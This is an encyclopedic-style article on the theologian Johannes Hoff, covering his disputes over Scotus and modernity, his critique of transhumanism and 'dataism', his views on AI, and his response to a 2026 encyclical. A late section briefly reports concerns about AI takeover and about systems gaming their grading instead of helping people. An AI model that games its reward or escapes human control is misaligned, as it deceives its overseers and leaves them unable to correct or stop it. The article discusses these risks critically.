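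In a passage quoted by Valentin, Hoff had by 2021 come to blame the "digital logic" of the Franciscans for a series of modern dualisms, among them will and knowledge, emotion and cognition, nature and grace, and faith and knowledge. His claim had also become stronger. In 2015 he said that the Franciscans had only "facilitated" modern thought and that the artists were the missing link, but in the preface to *Verteidigung des Heiligen* he traces both continental and analytic philosophy to a Franciscan "metaphysical rebellion", and counts Kant, Gottlob Frege, Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas among the followers of Scotus. Frege was a founder of modern logic and Adorno a Marxist critic of modern reason, so giving them the same label explains little about either.

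John Milbank and Catherine Pickstock had told a similar story of decline before him, and specialists had already attacked it. Richard Cross, a leading Scotus scholar, objects that univocity is a theory about concepts. Two things can fall under one concept without sharing any reality, so Scotus did not put God and creatures on the same level. O'Connell draws on another specialist, Timothy Noone, who calls the story "blaming the Franciscans" and says that Scotus largely continues Thomas Aquinas's theory of knowledge. Both thought we can gain reliable knowledge through the senses, against Henry of Ghent, who doubted it and was not a Franciscan.

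Hoff replied at length, relying on the French historian Olivier Boulnois. He granted that Scotus trusted the senses, but argued that in Scotus's theory abstract thought deals with an object detached from the existing thing. O'Connell answered that Scotus derives universal concepts from the senses. He added that Hoff assigns the older model to the tradition of the ancient philosopher Proclus, but the contrast between the two kinds of cause does not appear in Proclus's *Elements of Theology*. He also suspected that Hoff's definition of "representationalism" was circular, since Hoff applies the term to whatever shares a certain modern myth about knowledge and then finds representationalism at the origin of modernity.

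They also disagreed about whether Aquinas thought that things exist more truly in God's mind than in themselves. O'Connell said he did not, which Hoff called a simple error. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that things have a truer being in God's mind, but that a horse is more truly a horse in its own nature. The exchange shows how hard it is to sort medieval authors into two camps.

O'Connell is more convincing than Hoff on Aquinas and Scotus. Hoff's position is stronger on the later history, because scholars with no stake in Radical Orthodoxy also trace a line from Scotus to Kant. Hoff names the philosopher Ludger Honnefelder and the Freiburg theologian Magnus Striet, who welcome this line as part of the history of human freedom. Hoff says he disagrees with them about philosophy rather than history, so the historical evidence alone cannot show that modernity was a decline.

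### Hoff and Radical Orthodoxy

Moser and O'Connell both suspected that Hoff had taken his history from Radical Orthodoxy. Moser compared the movement's story to an echo chamber and complained that Hoff asserts the links between the Franciscans, Alberti and Descartes without demonstrating them. O'Connell praised the chapters on Cusa and Alberti but thought that Hoff had brought in Milbank's and Pickstock's ideas "under cover of darkness".

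Hoff called himself a descendant of the French line, which runs from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, to Derrida and Boulnois. He said German theologians hardly knew of Milbank when he first worked on these questions. His earlier books support this account of his philosophy, but on the history of theology he is much closer to Milbank and Pickstock. He found their work inspiring, though he said he would never subscribe to it blindly. He wanted to examine the political consequences of their rejection of liberalism, and he doubted Milbank's occasional promise to "out-narrate" the liberal tradition. He expected liberalism to survive as one tradition among several, without its old claim to neutrality.

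Valentin sees the same distance in the 2021 book. He reads Hoff as critical of theologians who think themselves orthodox while barricading themselves in their own specialty, and he defends Hoff against the charge of writing with reactionary intent. Valentin is not a detached reader, since Hoff thanks him in the preface for critical feedback. (Hoff also thanks Betz, the most sympathetic of the four *Syndicate* reviewers, for help with the final editing.) But the remarks of 2015 support Valentin's reading. Hoff agrees with much of Radical Orthodoxy's account of what is wrong but doubts its proposed solution.

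### Writing about technology, 2015 to 2019

Hoff told Moore that *The Analogical Turn* had been a preparatory study for a "post-digital" concept of reason. A post-digital thinker, in Hoff's sense, uses computers without taking calculation as the model for all thought. The word does not refer to a time after computers. In 2015 he also spoke to the Austrian weekly *Die Furche* about equal opportunity, the dark sides of digitisation and a spiritual crisis, in an interview titled "Living and Working as Free Citizens".

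"Liturgical Turn", a more academic essay on speaking of God in a post-digital world, followed in 2016. Its title connects the new subject with the book on Cusa, where liturgy trains people to direct their attention and praise. A second essay from that year is about what Christian orthodoxy means in such a world.

In June 2017 Hoff entered a public dispute by co-writing *Wider den Transhumanismus* ("Against Transhumanism"), an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that became known as a manifesto (Franck, Spiekermann et al., 2017). The article warns that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and neurotechnology increasingly allow human beings to direct their own evolution, and that this is dangerous. Hoff wrote it with his wife, Sarah Spiekermann; the psychologist Peter Hampson; the philosophers of technology Charles Ess and Mark Coeckelbergh; and Georg Franck, whom Hoff's own publication list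 leaves out.

Borrowing from the *Communist Manifesto*, they write that the spectre of transhumanism is haunting more than Europe. As Singer (2020) reports, they claim that its "priests and augurs" have already occupied research laboratories, universities, global companies and political institutions. By their definition, which Spiekermann quotes in *Combating Transhumanism*, transhumanists combine a low opinion of human nature with a superstitious belief in science as a saviour. They despise our fragility, our mortality and our embodied sense of *who* we are, as distinct from *what* we are.

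Few transhumanists would accept this definition, since many want to live longer precisely because they value being alive. The distinction between "who" and "what" is the more serious point, and it recalls Hoff's 1995 essay, in which he refused to let brain measurements decide who counts as a person. In her own, more economic commentary, Spiekermann expects the computer and drug industries to profit from implants and sensors, and fears a split between people who can still control their attention and people who depend on their devices. By 2020 Hoff had changed his approach. *Transhumanismus als Symptom symbolischer Verelendung* treats transhumanism as a symptom of the cultural decline of liberalism.

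In between, in 2018, Hoff published an article on Luther, "The Eclipse of Sacramental Realism in the Age of Reform". Sacramental realism is the belief that visible things can make an invisible reality present, as bread and wine do in the Eucharist. Hoff places its decline in the "Gutenberg galaxy", Marshall McLuhan's name for the culture that printing created. He had already argued in 2013 that Renaissance scholars separated the words of the Bible from the liturgy in which people heard them. The article on Luther added the printed page to his history of media, where it and the perspective picture are both part of the background to the computer.

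Hoff planned to combine these themes in an English book, "Magic Machines: Art, Technology and Sacramentality". Its introduction grew into the 608-page *Verteidigung des Heiligen*.

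## The anthropology of digital transformation and the views on AI

Hoff calls *Verteidigung des Heiligen* a polemic. He diagnoses the digital age in the first half and argues for Christian spirituality in the second. He agrees with philosophers of technology who consider the digital transformation the deepest break in civilisation since phonetic writing. He uses the term "digital transformation" for digital media's remaking of perception, thought and social life, and AI is one part of it.

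Hoff writes in the preface that people are gradually adapting their own intelligence to the data-based procedures of anonymous machines. He considers this the real danger, not the displacement of human intelligence by an artificial superintelligence, which Ray Kurzweil predicted around the turn of the millennium. He blames "solutionism", the belief that engineers, investors and managers can solve any problem precisely, rather than digital technology as such. He argues that transhumanism distracts people from the risks of the technical and economic decisions they are making now.

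In his 2020 essay on transhumanism, which condenses the book's argument, Hoff describes a modern hospital. Nurses used to have time to talk with patients and their relatives. Now management software tracks performance using indicators that leave out care, gratitude and shared joy. A nurse who works to these indicators will talk less, and her work will become more like a machine's even though no machine has outwitted her.

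Hoff supports such examples with statistics on burnout and on employees who do only what the rules require. These show widespread frustration, but staff shortages could cause it as easily as software. The management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal offers him better support, having argued that bad theories were destroying good management. Business students learn a model in which everyone calculates their own advantage, and as managers they monitor and reward people accordingly. Employees then have good reason to behave as the model predicts.

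### Nature, technology and culture

Hoff thinks transhumanists share a mistake with "bioconservatives" such as Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas, who want to protect human nature from technology. Following the philosopher Tamar Sharon, he says both sides picture an autonomous human being who can be defined apart from any tools. They disagree only about whether new tools will free or threaten this being.

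Hoff's alternative is a triangle of nature, technology and culture, in which none can be understood without the other two. He relies on the French palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that our ancestors' brains grew because they used tools, rather than the other way round. If this is right, the purely natural human being that bioconservatives want to protect never existed.

Hoff explains the triangle using the example of a love letter. Its writer follows a biological drive and uses a technology, such as a quill or an email program. Email is far more efficient, but that efficiency also fills everyone's inbox, until people are so busy communicating that they no longer have time to reproduce. Nobody planned this; it happens because tools merge with the lived body. Hoff notices his glasses only when they are dirty and his laptop only when the battery is flat. Similarly, a smartphone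 makes its owner want new things before the owner has decided what to do with it.

Hoff thinks transhumanists neglect culture because they treat it as a matter of marketing or design. Babies return a smile before they can speak, so people respond to love and sympathy long before they form plans. Stories and rituals cultivate these responses and give tools a place in a shared life. Hoff even counts the sacraments among our prostheses, citing Thomas Aquinas, who compared God's grace to the clothing and weapons that humans need because nature did not supply them.

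The triangle explains why inventions have unintended effects, but it offers no way to decide which inventions to accept. To make that decision, Hoff turns to the "discernment of spirits", the Christian practice of testing where an impulse leads, and to Foucault's technologies of the self. In an article that summarises parts of the book, Hoff (2022) argues that people need such practices more than ever to cultivate what distinguishes them from "probabilistic calculators". This advice is for individuals and communities. The book offers less to legislators, since Hoff says in the introduction that he has resisted the temptation to develop a political agenda.

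### Symbolic misery

Hoff takes much of his diagnosis from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher of technology. "Symbolic misery" is Stiegler's term for the impoverishment of shared meaning and feeling under industrial media. He explained it by extending Karl Marx's account of factory workers, who lost their craft knowledge to machines. Stiegler argued that in the twentieth century the culture industry similarly deprived people of their knowledge of how to live. In the digital age, political and business leaders are losing their judgement because they trust systems based on "big data" more than they trust educated people.

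Hoff sees a vicious circle in automated scoring. It discourages people from using their own intelligence in public affairs, and as people trust one another's judgement less, institutions need more scoring and surveillance to hold society together. He compares the resulting loss of mental variety to the loss of species.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has collected statistics that count against this picture of decline, and Hoff accepts many of them, including the falls in extreme poverty, child mortality and crime. He replies that people must also make such progress their own, through stories and shared memory, or they will not value it enough to keep it. (His 2024 article on Kant and cognitive science has the same title as Pinker's book, "Enlightenment Now!") The reply is reasonable, but in making it Hoff concedes that the liberal societies whose decline he describes have also made many lives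 longer and safer.

### Calculation and insight

Hoff calls the theory behind all this "dataism", the view that reality and the mind fundamentally consist of data and its processing. If the mind is software, it makes no difference whether a brain or a computer runs it. Transhumanists usually regard this view as the opposite of Descartes's division between mind and body, but Hoff considers it a more extreme version because it treats the body as a replaceable carrier. He adds that a process without experience or desires can "think" only figuratively.

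Hoff prefers a medieval distinction between *ratio*, which reasons step by step, and *intellectus*, which grasps what something means. A student can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. She has to work to reach that insight, but she cannot produce it by an act of will.

In *Umrisse einer trinitarischen Technikanthropologie* ("Outlines of a Trinitarian Anthropology of Technology", 2025), Hoff and Oliver Dürr, a theologian in Fribourg and Zurich, argue that modern thinkers have gradually lost sight of *intellectus*, or insight. Without it, they say, only memory and will remain, as in an aphorism by Nietzsche: memory says "I did that", pride says "I cannot have done that", and in the end memory gives in. Some modern theories therefore reduce people to products of past data, and others to wills that choose freely among options.

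Hoff and Dürr also appeal to research in cognitive science on how thinking depends on a body and its surroundings. A toad and a beetle in the same pond, for example, live in different worlds because different things matter to them. But they acknowledge that some researchers in this field describe the embodied mind in computational terms. Embodiment alone therefore does not refute dataism. A dataist can also say that insight is how a successful computation feels from within. To answer this, Hoff would have to show that the experience of insight does something no calculation could do. He could attempt this in his research project on embodied cognition, which runs until 2028.

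### Google's memory and Augustine's time

Hoff contrasts Google with Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop who wrote the *Confessions*. Augustine asked how time can exist for us when the past is gone and the future has not come. He answered that the soul stretches itself between past and future by remembering, attending and expecting. Edmund Husserl later described how a melody works in this way. Each note belongs to a tune only because the listener still holds on to the earlier notes and anticipates the next.

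For Hoff, a person exists by remembering and does not *have* a memory in the way a computer has a disk. The title of his Innsbruck inaugural lecture expresses this idea. Remembering can also change what the past means. As a boy, Augustine stole pears with his friends for the fun of it. After his conversion, he saw the prank as evidence of what was wrong with his life, though a record of the theft would have stayed the same.

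In the book, Hoff accuses Google of an attack on forgetting. With its "world memory", the company holds people to their stored traces and in effect tells them, "this is what you are". Hoff and Dürr describe how the internet can keep reminding people of things they would have done better to work through and forget, while more important memories fade because no device brings them up. They contrast this with a carefully assembled photo album, whose owner chose the pictures that do justice to the high and low points of a life, whereas an algorithm has to choose by other criteria.

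Hoff objects to automatic selection, not to records themselves. Augustine's own book is a record, and diaries have helped people understand themselves for centuries. Hoff's argument is persuasive against automatic selection but weaker as a defence of forgetting in general. The people who most want others to forget are sometimes those who have done harm, and their victims may need a record that nobody can reinterpret.

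### Receptivity to the holy

The second half of the book depends on Max Scheler (1874–1928), a German philosopher who held that we perceive values through feeling and that they form an objective order. He ranked health above pleasure, truth and beauty above health, and the holy above all. Hoff criticises parts of this theory but keeps its main idea. He writes in the preface that people differ from probabilistic machines because they have the gift of letting the presence of the holy inspire them to change, so that they mature into full persons.

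Conversion shows the contrast most clearly. A probabilistic system estimates what is likely from its data, using a standard that its makers chose. Someone who encounters the holy may discover that the standard they judged by was wrong, and start to live differently. Hoff therefore reverses the usual order of questions and argues that theologians should ask what is holy before they define the human being, because only the holy shows what "human" means.

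Readers who do not believe in an objective holy can accept that people sometimes change their deepest standards, but they will want another explanation. Hoff and Dürr allow for this by saying that other religious and even secular approaches are possible. The phrase "full persons" raises a harder problem within Hoff's own work. In his writings on brain death, he refused to make anyone's standing depend on what they could still do, yet a patient who cannot respond to anything cannot respond to the holy. His argument is consistent only if receptivity is a gift that belongs to every human life rather than an ability that people must display.

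### Critics and the Trinitarian outline

Mark Coeckelbergh, who co-signed the 2017 manifesto, admires the book's learning and agrees that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from more urgent problems. As a former co-author he is hardly neutral on that point, so his doubts carry more weight. He asks whether Hoff is too pessimistic about digital technologies as spiritual tools, and whether people could use AI on a path towards healing or liberation once they had freed it from transhumanist ideology. He also wonders whether Hoff, who attacks dualism throughout, is too dualistic about people and their machines.

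Valentin finds the diagnosis convincing but the book too long. He says Hoff could have saved about 150 pages by moving some of the historical material into four to six journal articles. He also thinks the last chapter lacks a clear subject. He had hoped it would develop Hoff's idea, introduced early in the second half, that spiritual seekers need guides to lead them by the hand. This matters for the argument because readers persuaded of the need for spiritual practice will want to know who should teach it.

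Hoff and Dürr partly answer Coeckelbergh in their 2025 article. They ask how people can design technology that enriches their lives, and refer to Sarah Spiekermann's method of "value-based engineering". They write that media can be sources of creativity or can drain people's energies, depending on the media's design and the practices around them.

Hoff and Dürr also disagree with Stiegler, whose view of technology they call tragic. Stiegler began from the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives abilities to the animals and forgets human beings. His brother Prometheus steals fire to make up for it, and the gods take revenge with Pandora's box. For Stiegler, technology is therefore both a remedy and a poison, and nobody can know which will prevail. In Genesis, by contrast, Adam and Eve tend a garden and name the animals before the Fall. Hoff and Dürr conclude that human skill belongs to a good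 creation and that people may hope to reconcile it with the rest of life.

The article is "Trinitarian" because Augustine found an image of the Trinity in memory, understanding and will. Christians believe that Father, Son and Spirit are each wholly God yet exist only in relation to one another. Likewise, none of the three mental activities works alone. Hoff had already given his triangle a Trinitarian reading in 2021, matching nature with the Father, technology with the Son and culture with the Spirit. Most of what he and Dürr say about memory does not depend on this doctrine. The doctrine adds a reason for hope, which will persuade mainly people who already accept the doctrine.

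### The encyclical of 2026

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a major teaching letter, on 25 May 2026. Its subject is how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). Hoff soon discussed it on a podcast, and in June he published an essay on the website of the journal *Communio*.

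According to *Hoff*, a report on that essay by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, Hoff called the encyclical a turning point for the Church and for civilisation. He wrote that theologians and politicians could no longer play down digital technology, and that the Church now needed a degree of "apocalyptic vigilance". He praised Leo for recognising that technical artefacts shape how people perceive, think and form their wills, and so are more than neutral tools. In his view, digital innovations are dangerous because a "Promethean" image of the human being drives their design. Hoff had been saying much the same since 2020, so his praise for the pope also restates his own position.

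The political part of the essay is newer. Hoff reads Leo as "postliberal" but distinguishes him from the American vice president, JD Vance, and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, a leading integralist. Integralists want the state to serve the ends of the Catholic faith. Hoff points out that Leo explicitly defends religious freedom and *Dignitatis humanae*, the Second Vatican Council's declaration on it.

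Hoff is equally firm against Habermas, whose theory of democracy he says only appears to be neutral about values, and against a liberal "fetish cult" of democratic procedures. He gives his argument in the 2020 essay. Habermas tries to derive binding norms from what people must presuppose when they argue honestly. Hoff answers that nobody learns in this way that a method of raising children is cruel, and that people learn it from experience or from stories like Dostoevsky's. This is a plausible account of how people form moral beliefs. But citizens who have learned from different stories still have to make laws together, and it is hard to see how they could without the procedures Hoff mocks. Religious freedom, which he defends against the integralists, also depends on these procedures.

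### Superintelligence after 2021

In the preface of 2021, Hoff denied that the danger was a superintelligence that would "displace" human intelligence. In 2025 he and Dürr used the same German verb, *verdrängen*, to warn that mindless technologies might displace living intelligence. The language had shifted, but they still meant that people could lose the habit of understanding, not that a machine could take power.

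Others did mean that. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has publicly put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, has warned that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Christiano fears that systems rewarded for high scores learn to game the grading instead of helping people. Such a system would be dangerous, even without insight or feelings, if it were very good at reaching the wrong goal.

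Hoff's dismissal of superintelligence has therefore held up poorly. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so even if these systems lack *intellectus*, they can do work that once seemed to require it. Hoff's distinction between calculation and insight does not set a limit on what calculation can achieve, so it gives no reason to rule out a machine that outperforms people at everything.

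The same progress does not affect his claims about lived experience. A correct proof does not show that the system felt anything while finding it, or that a mathematician will understand more after reading it. In 2021 Hoff also declined to discuss rights for robots as long as no technical path was in sight that would make them a serious philosophical question. Better performance is not such a path by his standards, because he has argued since 1995 that behaviour cannot settle who is conscious, and he ties our recognition of persons to a living body.

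Hoff was wrong to treat the two dangers as alternatives. If leaders lose their judgement by deferring to machines, as he and Stiegler feared, they will be less able to notice when a powerful system is pursuing the wrong goal, and less willing to stop it.
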